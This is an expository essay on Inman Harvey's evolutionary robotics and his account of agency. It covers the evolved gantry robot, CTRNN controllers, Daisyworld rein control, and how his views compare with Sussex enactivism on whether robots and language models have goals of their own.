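# Inman Harvey on agency, autonomy and machine minds

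## Who is Inman Harvey, and why did he evolve robots?

Inman Harvey is a researcher in artificial life, the study of living things through working models of them, and in evolutionary robotics, the design of robots' control systems (and sometimes their bodies) by artificial selection over many generations. He has worked at the University of Sussex in England, and since the early 1990s he has written about what cognition is and which systems have it, often in ways that bear on agency. An agent here means a system that acts in its surroundings for its own ends. Animals seem to qualify, thermostats don't seem to, and people disagree about robots and AI programs. In 2024 Harvey argued that AI systems have no agency or motivations of their own. He reached that view after three decades of building machines meant to show that machines can have cognitive abilities, and his reasons draw on his work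 with robots.

Harvey was a founder-member of the Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems group at Sussex and directed the master's course of the same name, according to the announcement of his 2007 talk *Evolutionary Robotics*. Harvey, Husbands and colleagues (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, surveyed the group's early work, which ranged from simulated robots to a real one whose controller they evolved directly in hardware. On an old home page, Harvey lists a six-legged walking machine that was built to carry a person but was about 100 kilograms too heavy. He also lists his "pet hates" there, mainly the careless use of words such as "internal representation", "information" and "computation". The later entries in *Publications by Inman Harvey*, which run up to the 2024 article on AI and motivation, cover Gaia theory, Pacific navigation and the origin of organisms, and include several papers with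 his Sussex colleague Ezequiel Di Paolo.

### The robot as a little scientist

Harvey opposed what its critics call GOFAI, "good old-fashioned AI", which treats thinking as computation over internal symbols. In robotics this produced a design that the roboticist Rodney Brooks called sense-model-plan-act. To cross a room, a robot of this kind first takes a camera image and uses it to build an internal model, with a chair at one set of coordinates and a door at another. It then searches the model for a clear path and turns the path into commands to its wheels. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* (2005), Harvey describes such a robot as a little scientist-spectator, collecting facts about a world it stands outside.

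Harvey's main objection to treating the brain as a computer is that it confuses the scientist's problem with the animal's. An astronomer computes the date of the next eclipse, but the sun, moon and earth compute nothing as they move. Similarly, a biologist might write a program that predicts a small animal's next step, but that wouldn't mean the animal or its brain runs such a program. Harvey is equally suspicious of talk about symbols inside the head. He says a symbol is something one person uses to refer to an object for another person, so anyone who finds a representation inside a network must explain who is using it and for whom. An observer can divide the network into modules and treat them as communicating with each other, but those divisions are the observer's choice.

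The eclipse argument shows that a system can behave in a computable way without computing. It doesn't show that brains are such systems, so a defender of GOFAI could accept everything Harvey says about the moon.

Harvey also had an engineering reason to evolve robots. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1992), Harvey, Husbands and Cliff judged that the robots of their day were fragile and needed a great deal of computation, and blamed the assumption that perception, planning and action can be analysed separately. Brooks had already dropped that assumption and built robots in layers, each running all the way from sensors to motors, adding new layers on top of working ones. Harvey and his co-authors admired this approach but thought it would soon reach its limit, because the designer must foresee how every layer will interact with every other, and the number of possible interactions grows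 much faster than the number of layers.

They wanted robots that were situated and embodied. A situated robot continuously responds to its surroundings, and its actions change what it responds to. When it turns its head, for example, it changes what it sees next. An embodied robot has a body, physical or simulated, whose properties help produce its behaviour. Harvey described such robots using the mathematics of dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a set of variables, each with a rule, usually a differential equation, that gives its rate of change from the current values of the variables. A swinging pendulum needs two variables, its angle and angular velocity. A robot's controller may need dozens, some of which depend on sensors and some drive motors, so the controller and the room are in effect two dynamical systems, each disturbing the other.

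### Evolving a controller

Nobody knows how to write by hand the equations that make a robot do something interesting, so Harvey bred them, much as farmers breed crops and livestock.

The experimenter first decides how a string of symbols, the genotype, will specify a controller. In the simplest scheme the genotype is a blueprint, in which one stretch of 0s and 1s determines whether unit 3 connects to unit 7 and another determines how strongly. The experimenter generates a population of genotypes, usually at random, builds the controller that each one specifies, and lets it run the robot for a fixed time. There is usually only one robot, so the controllers run it in turn. A formula called the fitness function scores each run. Genotypes with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Their offspring combine parts of the parents' strings, with a few random changes, and the experimenter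 tests the new generation on the robot. The cycle repeats for tens or thousands of generations.

A robot's controller never receives its own score, so a robot that does badly has no chance to correct itself. Its genotype leaves fewer copies. Harvey calls the resulting robots autonomous in the modest, operational sense that their control systems are self-contained and run without the experimenter adjusting their internal workings.

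For the controller itself, one of his favourite choices was the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. The canonical equation, which appears in *Reinforcement Learning for Central Pattern Generation in Dynamical Recurrent Neural Networks* among many other places, gives the rate of change of each artificial neuron *i* in a network of *N*:

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

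Here $y_i$ is the neuron's state, roughly analogous to a nerve cell's electrical potential. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly that state changes. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and is negative if the connection is inhibitory. The bias $\theta_j$ shifts the level at which neuron *j* becomes active. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its output represents a firing rate. The term $I_i$ is external input, such as a sensor reading.

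The term $-y_i$ makes each neuron leak. Without connections or input, its state decays towards zero, falling to about 37% of its starting value after a time $\tau_i$. The connections can counteract this leak, and since they may form loops, activity can keep circulating after a stimulus ends. With a suitable bias, a single neuron that excites itself with a weight above 4 has two stable resting levels, and a brief input can switch it from one to the other. So the network's response depends on its history as well as its present input, even though its weights never change.

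A genotype for a network of this kind only needs to list the numbers. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013) began its artificial selection with three fully connected neurons, which have nine weights, three biases and three time constants. Harvey also cites a theorem of Funahashi and Nakamura that a CTRNN with enough neurons can approximate any smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes. This means that a suitable network exists, but does not guarantee that selection will find it.

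### The triangle and the rectangle

The best-known early demonstration used a cruder network and a real camera. In *Seeing the Light*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) wanted to evolve visual behaviour without simulating vision, which takes a lot of computation as soon as the scene is at all complicated. They hung a cylindrical robot, 15 centimetres across, from a motorised overhead frame that could carry it anywhere in a small arena. A camera in the robot pointed down at a tilted mirror, and turning the mirror had the same effect as turning the robot's head. The frame moved the robot as if it were driven by a pair of wheels. It also let a computer track the robot's position for scoring and return it to the start after each trial, so evolution could continue unattended.

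The controller received only brightness readings, on a scale from 0 to 15, from three circular patches of the camera picture. One part of the genotype determined the position and size of these patches and another determined the network's wiring, so eye and brain evolved together. Each unit in the network added up its excitatory inputs and some random noise and passed on a value between 0 and 1. If its excitation exceeded a threshold, it could also send a veto that silenced other units. All connections had the same strength, so selection could act only on the position and size of the patches, the number of units and the pattern of connections.

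The population was 30, and each generation took about an hour and a half to test. The best controller passed unchanged into the next generation and was twice as likely to breed as the median one. Two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations. The experimenters then watched a random population, picked one robot whose forward movement changed when a white target came into view, and filled the next population with its clones. In fewer than ten generations, this population produced controllers that approached a wide white strip. The experimenters continued the run, and within six more generations it produced controllers that approached a narrow strip.

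The population that had mastered the narrow strip then faced two white paper shapes on a dark wall: an isosceles triangle and a rectangle, both 21 centimetres wide and 29.5 high. The robot started from four positions and headings near the opposite wall, chosen so as to favour neither shape. Its score was a sum over 20 moments in the trial:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{20} (b_i - p_i)$$

The reward $b_i$ was $D - d_i$, where $D$ is the triangle's distance from a fixed corner of the frame and $d_i$ is the robot's distance from the triangle at that moment. The reward tripled once the robot came within a set distance of the triangle. The penalty $p_i$ was zero unless the robot came that close to the rectangle.

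After about 15 generations the fittest controllers went to the triangle and avoided the rectangle from all four starting points. The best one did much the same from many other positions near the far wall.

Harvey and his co-authors then traced how its network did this. It used only two of the three patches, and its behaviour came down to a short list of responses:

| Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Movement |
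|---|---|---|
| dark | dark | turn on the spot |
| bright | dark | turn |
| fairly bright | fairly bright | turn |
| bright | bright | turn |
| dark | bright | go straight ahead |

The robot turned until patch 2 fell on something white while patch 1 stayed dark, then drove forward. This could happen at the edge of either shape. As the robot neared the rectangle, both patches filled with white and it turned away, towards the triangle. Nearing the triangle also brightened patch 1, but because of where the patches lay relative to the triangle's outline, a slight turn darkened patch 1 again while patch 2 stayed bright, so the robot carried on with a small wobble in its path.

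The evolved robot told the shapes apart by moving, whereas a sense-model-plan-act robot would have classified them first and moved afterwards. The analysis found no unit whose activity stood for "triangle". Harvey has cases like this in mind when he says that evolved networks typically contain no perception module, no planning module and no obvious stand-ins for outside objects.

The result is small, and the experimenters acknowledged that they had too few runs for any statistical claim. Selection also retains whatever raises the score, including things the experimenter doesn't know about. Some of the controllers evolved for the narrow strip depended on accidental features of the room, and in later tests they followed reflected spots of light along the walls. Others that worked by day failed under artificial light at night. A software error had switched off the touch sensors and left one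 of their input units producing random noise, which a successful controller for the narrow strip relied on to turn.

### Philosophy of mind with a screwdriver

In 2000 Harvey published "Robotics: Philosophy of Mind using a Screwdriver", and he has used "philosophy of mind using a screwdriver" ever since to describe what he thinks such experiments can do. Suppose, for example, someone claims that telling shapes apart by sight needs a special ingredient, such as an inner model or something no mechanism could supply. Harvey builds a machine without that ingredient, from parts he can list in full, with "nothing up our sleeves", as he puts it. If the machine can tell the shapes apart, the claim is false. He calls this an existence proof.

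For the proof to work, the list of parts must use purely physical terms. A clockmaker can specify pendulum, weights and cogs without mentioning timekeeping, and Harvey wants robot builders to do the same. If a builder lists an infra-red sensor's output voltage as "distance to wall", the builder has assumed part of the mind that the mechanism was supposed to explain. Evolution helps because the experimenter does not have to decide in advance what each part is for. Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, recommended the method for its "minimal (or controllable) prejudices". Building a robot also tests the builder's philosophy in a way that a thought experiment cannot, because a robot based on a careless assumption may fail, for example by spinning in a corner.

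A critic can still deny that the machine has the ability at all. The critic might say that the gantry robot merely keeps a bright patch next to a dark one and does not recognise triangles. Harvey would reply that we can sensibly say an object exists for a robot when the robot's physical coupling with the object produces behaviour that correlates with the object's presence. By that standard, the triangle exists for the robot. This will not persuade someone who means more than that by "recognition", and further work on the machine will not settle the disagreement, because it is now about what the word means.

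Harvey acknowledges that a mechanism that produces a behaviour in a robot may not be the one that animals or humans use. The gantry experiment refutes the claim that telling these two shapes apart requires an internal model of them, but it doesn't show whether a bee or a person has one.

A more important limit for agency is that the experimenters chose the score. Harvey acknowledges that the selection pressures come from thinking about the intended behaviour in what he calls mentalese, the vocabulary of goals, beliefs and desires, even though the genotype specifies only physical parts. He also warns that the score must be chosen carefully, because rewarding a robot for the distance it covers on a crowded floor typically produces one that races round in a tight circle. On the gantry, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff chose to reward approaching triangles and penalise approaching rectangles, and they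 had picked the founder of the population by eye. If they had swapped the two terms in the formula, the same procedure would have selected for seeking rectangles. Nothing in the robot's own workings depended on reaching either shape. The existence proof therefore applies to the behaviour but not to the goal, which the experimenters supplied. Harvey himself later distinguished an agent's concerns from those of its designer, and in his 2007 talk he asked whether evolutionary robotics might one day produce robots that "really want to do things", as opposed to going through the motions.

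## What makes something an agent, in Harvey's account?

Harvey answers this question across papers on other subjects, including the word "representation", the origins of reason and the temperature of an imaginary planet. He comes closest to a definition in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, where he discusses which things we may describe as having goals and desires. He says such terms suit only living creatures, which have survival as a primary goal and other goals derived from it. He adds that we may "(cautiously)" extend the terms to artificial creatures where appropriate. He gives no rule for when that is, but his arguments about minds, symbols, evolution and regulation narrow it down.

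### A clock that runs fast

Harvey wants robot builders to avoid mental terms, or "mentalese", when describing a robot's parts, because he denies that a state of mind is a state of the brain. He gives the analogy of a clock, which can run fast although "running fast" is not a state of any cog, or even of all the clockwork together.

Whether a clock runs fast or slow depends on its mechanism, on where it stands and on the standard we compare it with. A clock that runs at the wrong rate usually has a physical fault, such as a pendulum of the wrong length. But a pendulum clock that keeps good time at sea level loses time on a high mountain, where gravity is slightly weaker, even though its parts are the same.

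Harvey blames part of the confusion on the word "state". In the mathematics of dynamical systems, a state is the value of every variable at one instant. Those values change constantly in a working brain, whereas a belief or a fear lasts. People who say that fear is a brain state therefore tend to mean that some part of the brain holds a steady pattern while the fear lasts, whatever the rest of the brain is doing. But Harvey says that some robots display mental states with no such pattern in their artificial brains, and that explaining those states also requires describing the robot's surroundings and what it is doing there.

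The gantry robot is a plausible example, though Harvey doesn't use it to make this point. Its network responded the same way to an edge of either shape, and only the movement that followed determined where the robot ended up.

Such a robot shows that a mental state can lack a correlate inside the brain, though human pain might still have one. A critic who doesn't accept that the robot has mental states will reject even this example.

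Harvey sometimes requires very little of a machine before applying mental words to it. He describes a toy known as a Braitenberg vehicle, which has two light sensors at the front, each wired to the motor of the wheel on the opposite side. Both wheels turn slowly in the dark, and light on a sensor speeds up the wheel it is wired to. A lamp on the left therefore speeds up the right wheel and turns the vehicle towards the lamp. If the lamp moves, the vehicle follows it. Harvey says an observer naturally describes this in the language of intentions, and he uses the example to explain how bacteria can pursue goals without conscious intentions.

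Yet the vehicle loses nothing if it misses the lamp, so it doesn't meet his condition that goals rest on survival. The two standards can be reconciled if goal-directed behaviour is easy to produce and having goals of one's own requires something more.

### Who uses the representation?

One candidate for the extra ingredient is an inner representation of the goal, a way of thinking Harvey has opposed for most of his career. On this view, a system has an aim if something inside it stands for the state it is trying to reach. In *Untimed and Misrepresented* (1992), he argued that the computer metaphor for the mind had outlived its usefulness and that connectionism, the study of neural networks, still relied on it. He published a paper called "Misrepresentations" in 2008, and Robohub's *ShanghAI Lectures* (2014) includes his 2011 talk on the little men we don't have inside our heads.

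His argument rests on the formula "P is used by Q to represent R to S". When a programmer calls a variable *pop_size*, P is the variable, Q is the programmer, R is the size of some population, and S is anyone who reads the program, including the programmer. The link between P and R is a convention. Many Europeans and Americans beckon by crooking a forefinger, while Turks flap a downturned hand, and either gesture works only among people who share the convention. Harvey therefore asks who Q and S are, and wants at least a suggestion of how their convention arose.

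Harvey does not spell this out, but if Q and S must be agents, then inner representations cannot explain what makes a mechanism an agent, because the explanation already assumes an agent inside the mechanism. A thermostat's dial represents 20 degrees to the householder who set it, but that does not give the thermostat an aim. Harvey doesn't mind people explaining central heating as a little person who checks the temperature and sends a message to the boiler. He objects only to using such metaphors to explain how minds relate to mechanisms, since the metaphors already include a mind.

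Defenders of representation usually reply that the user need not be a person. One part of the brain can produce a signal that another part uses, as when visual areas send signals to the areas that control reaching. Harvey accepts that one layer of a network can be Q and the next layer S, but the representation then exists only relative to the observer's division of the network. A computer program has a listing that shows its modules, whereas a trained network's units and connections could be divided in many ways, with little reason to prefer one over another. One might prefer divisions with many connections inside each module and few between modules, but Harvey points out that the most common division, into layers, usually doesn't meet that criterion.

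This answer is stronger against artificial networks than against brains. The optic nerve is a narrow channel between two densely connected pieces of tissue, whether or not an anatomist draws a boundary there. Natural selection might also determine which part is the user without an observer, if one structure spread through a population because it responded usefully to signals from another. Harvey could reply that the parts still share no convention and so refer to nothing, but the dispute would then be largely about words.

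The outcome hardly matters for agency. In this weaker sense of "use", a thermostat's switch uses the bending of a metal strip, so devices that few people would call agents have representations of this kind.

### A "want" from an "is"

Harvey proposes that wants come from evolution. About four billion years ago, simple creatures began to make imperfect copies of themselves. Those that happened to be better at extracting nutrients and avoiding harm left more offspring, which tended to inherit whatever had helped. Over many generations this produced organisms with needs and with behaviour that tended to satisfy them. Harvey thinks Darwin showed how to derive a "want" from an "is", though he shares philosophers' long-standing suspicion of deriving an "ought" from an "is".

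Harvey separates two senses of "rational" to allow for this. Rational_a means explicit reasoning, which he thinks only humans do because it needs language. Aeronautical engineers use it to choose the curves of an aeroplane. Rational_b describes anything that looks as though someone had reasoned it out, such as the curves of a dolphin, which are close to ideal for swimming although nobody designed them. Behaviour can be rational_b too. Harvey's example is a plant, *Malvastrum rotundifolium*, that turns during the night to face where the sun will rise. In experiments, some plants of this sort took only a couple of days to learn a new direction for the dawn.

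Rational_b came billions of years before explicit reasoning, which Harvey suggests evolved because it suited the way humans had come to live. An agent in his sense therefore doesn't have to reason about its aims, or know that it has any.

Being rational_b is not enough for wanting, since a dolphin's outline is rational_b but wants nothing. Harvey's account also includes needs, which have a different source. Selection explains why a bacterium swims towards sugar, but the bacterium needs sugar because it starves without it, and it would starve even if it had come into existence by accident a minute ago. Harvey does not separate having needs from being shaped by selection. This causes no problem for living things, because everything that natural selection has shaped can also die.

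Harvey's robots were products of selection but had no wants of their own. The gantry robot's controller came from heredity, variation and selection, just as the bacterium did. If selection were enough to produce wants, the robot would want triangles. The obvious reply is that the goal was the experimenters', not the robot's. Harvey put this contrast into the title of a 2020 conference paper, "What Matters? Agent Concerns, Agent-designer Concerns". In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) criticises AI research in general because designers assign the tasks, which have no relevance for the agent itself.

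But a human selector can't be the whole difference. Farmers have decided for thousands of years which cows will breed, and a dairy cow's enormous milk yield reflects the farmer's concerns. Her hunger is still her own, because she will die if she doesn't eat. The gantry robot has nothing that corresponds to this hunger, since a bad run made no difference to the robot itself.

If the experimenter had instead rewarded robots for keeping their own batteries charged, the score would still be the experimenter's choice. But after the experiment, a robot that stopped recharging would soon stop working, regardless of what had been rewarded. That robot has a better claim to a concern of its own because it must recharge to keep running, whereas its breeding explains only why it is good at recharging.

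Survival alone can't explain wants, even in nature. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn once and die. If anything in a fish counts as a want, the drive to make that journey does, even though the journey kills the fish. Harvey would have to stretch "derived from survival" to cover reproduction as well.

### Two reins on an imaginary planet

Harvey's work on self-maintenance concerns homeostasis, which means keeping a vital variable within the limits a system needs to persist. Human body temperature, for example, must stay between about 35 and 41 degrees Celsius. The model he uses, Daisyworld, began as a thought experiment about the Earth. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, imagined a planet where only black and white daisies grow. Black daisies warm their surroundings by absorbing sunlight, and white daisies cool theirs by reflecting it. As the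 planet's sun slowly brightens, the mix of daisies shifts from black to white, which keeps the temperature near the daisies' optimum over a wide range of sunlight.

Harvey (2004), in *Homeostasis and rein control*, simplified this model and used it to illustrate a principle from physiology. A rein can pull but cannot push, so a rider needs two. Similarly, many bodily variables seem to have two control mechanisms, each pulling in one direction, as when sweating cools the body and shivering warms it. In Daisyworld, the two kinds of daisy act as the two reins.

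Dyke and Harvey (2006), in *Pushing Up The Daisies*, give figures for this simplified model that make a worked example possible. The two kinds of daisy grow in separate beds, and some heat flows between the beds. Temperatures are in arbitrary units. Daisies of either colour do best at 100 and die below 90 or above 110. The share *D* of a bed that they cover depends on its temperature *T*:

$$D = \max\left(1 - \frac{|100 - T|}{10},\; 0\right)$$

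Harvey calls this a hat function because its graph rises to a point at 100 and slopes down to zero on each side. A bare bed's temperature equals the star's setting, *S*, so without feedback life is possible only while *S* is between 90 and 110, a range of 20 units.

Now plant white daisies only. In Dyke and Harvey's results these survive until the star reaches 140, at which point they cover the whole bed and hold it at 100. Full cover therefore cools the bed to five-sevenths of its bare temperature. If the cooling is proportional to the cover, then

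$$T = S\left(1 - \tfrac{2}{7}D\right)$$

Each equation needs the other's answer, so one solves them together. With the star at 120, the stable solution has daisies on 68% of the bed and a temperature of 96.8. If a few more daisies grow, the bed cools and some die back. If a few die, the bed warms towards 100 and others replace them. As the star slowly brightens, the solutions run as follows:

| Star (and bare bed) | White daisy cover | Bed with white daisies |
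|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0% | 90.0 |
| 100 | 26% | 92.6 |
| 110 | 48% | 94.8 |
| 120 | 68% | 96.8 |
| 130 | 85% | 98.5 |
| 140 | 100% | 100.0 |

While the star's setting rises by 50 units, the bed warms by only 10. The feedback widens the range of conditions the daisies can survive from 20 units to 50. When the setting goes just above 140, the daisies can't cool the bed any further. The bed warms past 100, some daisies die, the bed warms further, and the whole population collapses.

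Homeostasis is more surprising with black daisies because their feedback is positive. More daisies make more heat, and in the cold more heat makes more daisies. This runaway growth ends only past the optimum temperature, where further heat kills daisies. If black daisies warm their bed in the same proportion as white ones cool theirs, then with the star at 85, too cold for daisies to grow on a bare bed, an established population settles at 73% cover and the bed at 102.7 units. This is why Harvey could say that a hat function combined with any feedback, positive or negative, can produce homeostasis. Dyke and Harvey found that when both beds were planted and the star first brightened and then dimmed, both species survived from 81.32 to 140, almost three times the range without feedback.

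Whether white daisies can grow depends on the system's history as well as the star's current level. With the star at 120, a bed full of white daisies survives, but a bare bed is too hot for seeds to start. After a collapse at 140, the star must drop to 110 before white daisies return. Making the daisies hardier can also narrow the range in which both species survive. When Dyke and Harvey let both tolerate 85 to 115, that range shrank from 58.68 units to 47.33. The hardier black daisies lingered in the heat and warmed the neighbouring bed, so the white ones reached the limit of their cooling sooner. This did not seem to happen in the original Daisyworld, so it may be a quirk of the simpler model. *Daisyworld and physiological rein control* compared Daisyworld with models from physiology and found effective, robust control in both.

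### From daisies to behaviour

Harvey's 2004 paper applied rein control to perception in a simulated robot. Dyke and Harvey (2005), in *Hysteresis and the Limits of Homeostasis*, used an even simpler model to link temperature to behaviour. In it, two cable cars sit at the bottom of a valley, joined by a spring. Each car has a solar panel on its roof that powers a motor, which can only pull the car up its own side of the valley. The panel gives most power when the light is directly overhead and less as the light moves away in either direction, so its output also follows a hat function. Gravity and the spring pull the cars back.

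When a light moves back and forth across the valley, the cars follow it and keep it between them. Neither car has a mechanism for following. The left-hand motor, for example, only pulls left, but it weakens as the light moves right, and the car slides back down after the light. The same arrangement that keeps a bed of daisies at a livable temperature also produces what looks like pursuit.

No single part controls either system. The daisies and the temperature determine each other. Harvey has returned to such loops several times, in a 2018 commentary where he asks "What stabilises the daisies?" and in a 2019 article, "Circular causation, circular cognition", which he subtitled a tour around some common confusions. The two equations above have a definite solution, even though a causal loop can look like a circular argument, and it would be a mistake to ask which of them came first. Regulation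 is a property of the whole loop, just as running fast is a property of the whole clock and not of any one cog.

The daisies and cable cars in Dyke and Harvey's simulations regulate something, but they lose little when regulation fails. A minimum of seed always survives a collapse, and a cable car that has lost the light stays at the bottom of the valley until the light returns. The models leave out the way a living body breaks down when regulation fails. As Dyke and Harvey remark, a human corpse would not revive if its temperature came back within limits.

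### What Harvey requires

Situatedness is the condition for agency that Harvey comes closest to treating as necessary. He thinks the behaviour worth explaining arises from the interaction between an agent and surroundings that its actions change, and he calls the computational approach "simply inappropriate" for building autonomous robots. But situatedness can't be sufficient, since a thermostat also responds to a temperature it helps to change.

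Harvey requires a body only in a loose sense. He lists desire and fear among the things researchers might one day demonstrate in a simulated creature, so the body need not be biological or even physical.

Goal-directed behaviour does not require evolution, because anyone can wire up a Braitenberg vehicle by hand, and Harvey recommends Brooks's hand-built layers as another way to design robots. He presents evolution as a process that did produce wants, but does not say that only evolution could. Evolution also cannot be sufficient for wants if, as his 2020 title implies, a designer's concerns differ from an agent's. If it were sufficient, his evolved robots would have acquired concerns of their own long ago.

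Self-maintenance has the least clear role in Harvey's account. His remark about survival makes it look necessary, at least in the clear cases. Regulation alone is evidently not enough for him, since he and Dyke warn the reader that they are anthropomorphising when they describe a cable car as running away from the light. He leaves open whether an artificial creature must have something to lose before we can say that it wants anything. The survival condition suggests that it must, but his willingness to look for desire in a simulation suggests otherwise, unless the simulated creature can die.

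## Where do Harvey and the Sussex enactivists agree and differ?

Enactivism is the view that mind arises in the activity by which a living being maintains itself and makes sense of its world. Enactivists answer the question that Harvey leaves open by holding that nothing can matter to a system unless the system could cease to exist and acts to prevent that. Ezequiel Di Paolo developed enactivism while he and Harvey were colleagues at Sussex. Di Paolo also evolved robots, using the same kind of neural network as Harvey, and concluded that they had no goals of their own.

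### Making oneself

The enactivist account starts from autopoiesis, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. A system is autopoietic if it continually produces the components and boundary that constitute it. The standard example is a living cell. Its metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of that metabolism together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own machinery and walls.

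Varela later extended the idea beyond chemistry. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, define an autonomous system as a set of processes that generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. Each process must depend on at least one other process in the set, though it may also need things from outside, such as food. The conditions are precarious if the processes would run down once separated, even in unchanged surroundings. For example, a cell's chemistry stops soon after the cell bursts, but a motor remains a motor after someone removes it from a robot.

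This is autonomy in the constitutive sense. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, distinguish it from the sense common in robotics, where a robot is "autonomous" if its behaviour is independent of the experimenter in some relevant way. They cite the 2005 survey by Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues as progress on robots that are autonomous in this second sense. Harvey claims only this kind of autonomy for his robots, so the two sides mean different things by the word here and don't contradict each other.

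In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo argued that self-production still isn't enough for things to matter to a system. A system either goes on producing itself or stops, and this alone doesn't make one survivable situation better than another. He therefore added adaptivity, a system's capacity to monitor and regulate its own approach to the limits of its viability. Suppose two cells live in a pond that is slowly turning acid. One repairs its membrane at a constant rate until the acid kills it. The other registers that its condition is worsening while it is still healthy, and swims away. Both are autopoietic, but only the second is adaptive. In Di Paolo's more exact version, an adaptive system near its limits responds differently to changes that take it towards them and changes that take it away, and its responses tend to halt or reverse the approach.

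### Three conditions on agency

Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde turned these ideas into a definition with three conditions in *Defining Agency* (2009). Individuality means an agent must produce or sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Normativity means its own conditions of survival must determine what counts as success or failure for it. Interactional asymmetry means the agent must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings and must adjust them to suit those norms. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate asymmetry with a nurse caring for a hospital patient. The nurse's work is good for the patient by the patient's own norms, but the patient isn't the one acting.

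A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the bacterium itself and also makes sugar good for it and certain poisons bad, and the bacterium moves to get more sugar. The table compares the bacterium with an evolved light-seeking robot and a language model.

| Condition | Bacterium | Evolved light-seeking robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Makes its own parts and membrane | Engineers build and repair it | People and machines keep it running |
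| Normativity | Dies if it fails to feed | The experimenter's score defines failure | Developers' training objectives define failure |
| Interactional asymmetry | Regulates its movement to stay alive | Steers itself, but not to meet norms of its own | Partial: a prompt starts it, though it can then direct itself to some extent |

Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what the individual would be in the case of a language model. It might be the input as the model transforms it, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

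Barandiaran and Almendros think the model partly meets the asymmetry condition because it feeds its own output back to itself. Engineers strengthen this effect when they add memory, planning and tools to turn a model into what the industry calls an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the plain model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave himself notes.

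Their evidence on normativity is weaker. They say that a model doesn't detect its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to check, but models trained to reason at length now often detect them unprompted. This doesn't refute the enactivist argument, because that argument depends on where the standard of correctness comes from, and even a model that checks its arithmetic perfectly has nothing to lose if the answer is wrong.

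### A robot with its eyes swapped

In an experiment published in 2000, Di Paolo tried to make robots more like living things. People who wear goggles that invert their view stumble at first but adapt over several days. Di Paolo wanted a robot that could recover from a similar disruption it had not encountered during its evolution. He borrowed the British cybernetician Ross Ashby's idea that when a vital variable leaves its safe range, the system changes its internal organisation until the variable returns.

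The robot was a simulated disc with two light sensors, two motors and a continuous-time recurrent neural network, the kind of network that Harvey favoured. It had to approach a series of lamps, one at a time. Each artificial neuron had a band of acceptable firing rates. While a neuron stayed inside its band, its incoming connections kept their strengths, and when it strayed outside, they began to change. Evolution chose a rule for each connection. One of the rules, leaving aside a factor that kept the strengths within limits, was

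$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta_{ij}\, p_j\, z_i z_j$$

Here $\Delta w_{ij}$ is the change in the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j*, $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two firing rates, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a rate of change that evolution also set. The term $p_j$ is zero while neuron *j* is inside its band and moves away from zero as the neuron gets further outside it.

Robots scored higher for reaching the lamps, staying near them, and keeping their neurons inside their bands. Selection therefore favoured robots whose networks were stable while they sought light. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, and the robots at first moved away from the lamps. In the successful cases, this pushed neurons out of their bands, the connections changed, and the robot eventually approached lamps again, although no robot had experienced swapped sensors during evolution.

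Unlike Harvey's gantry robot, Di Paolo's had an internal condition that failure disturbed, and it reorganised itself until it had restored that condition. Di Paolo didn't think this was a concern, although it looks more like one. In 2007 he and Hiroyuki Iizuka used the same mechanism to model a robot's preferences. They warned that a model of autonomy is very different from an instance of it. They say that the goals of an externally designed robot belong to its designer, even if the designer also planned how the robot would change.

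The experiment supports them. The experimenter chose the goal, as on Harvey's gantry, and Di Paolo could presumably have paired stability with avoiding light instead. Leaving its band also doesn't harm a neuron. Its connections change because a rule changes them, and the neuron would continue to exist if they didn't. Froese and Di Paolo add that in such work the experimenter still decides in advance what counts as the individual, whereas a cell determines that itself.

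### What they share

Harvey and Di Paolo agreed on method, and both explain behaviour by the interaction of brain, body and surroundings. They wrote together about the scope of evolutionary synthesis and dynamical analysis in 2003, recommended evolutionary robotics as a scientific tool in 2005, and contributed the chapter "Evolutionary Pathways" to a 2014 book they helped edit. Harvey also lists joint papers on walking machines and the regulation of environments. Di Paolo and Iizuka thought evolutionary robotics was still far from achieving constitutive autonomy but might be the surest route to it.

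Harvey also took an interest in autopoiesis. In 2008 he and Nathaniel Virgo presented an abstract that modelled it with reaction-diffusion spots, which are patches of chemical activity that persist by consuming a substance around them. In 2019 he described his views as close to those of the enactivists, although he hadn't used their language.

Harvey came closest to the Sussex enactivists in "Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms" (2023), which he wrote with Matthew Egbert, Tom Froese and six others. They proposed that the forerunners of life may already have behaved in ways that helped them persist, responding to their own health by, for example, moving on when they were doing badly. They argued from simple non-living systems that such behaviour could have come before Darwinian evolution. This is close to Di Paolo's adaptivity. It also fills a gap in Harvey's earlier account, in which evolution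 produced creatures with wants, by allowing an entity to act for its own survival before natural selection has shaped it.

### What matters to a cyclone

In a 2019 article about John Stewart, Harvey explained how far he agreed with autopoietic theory. Stewart had called a 1991 conference talk "Cognition = Life", but Harvey denied that the two are equal. He takes cognition to be about the relationships between a living organism and whatever concerns it, so "life" and "cognition" are different kinds of term, though each in some sense entails the other.

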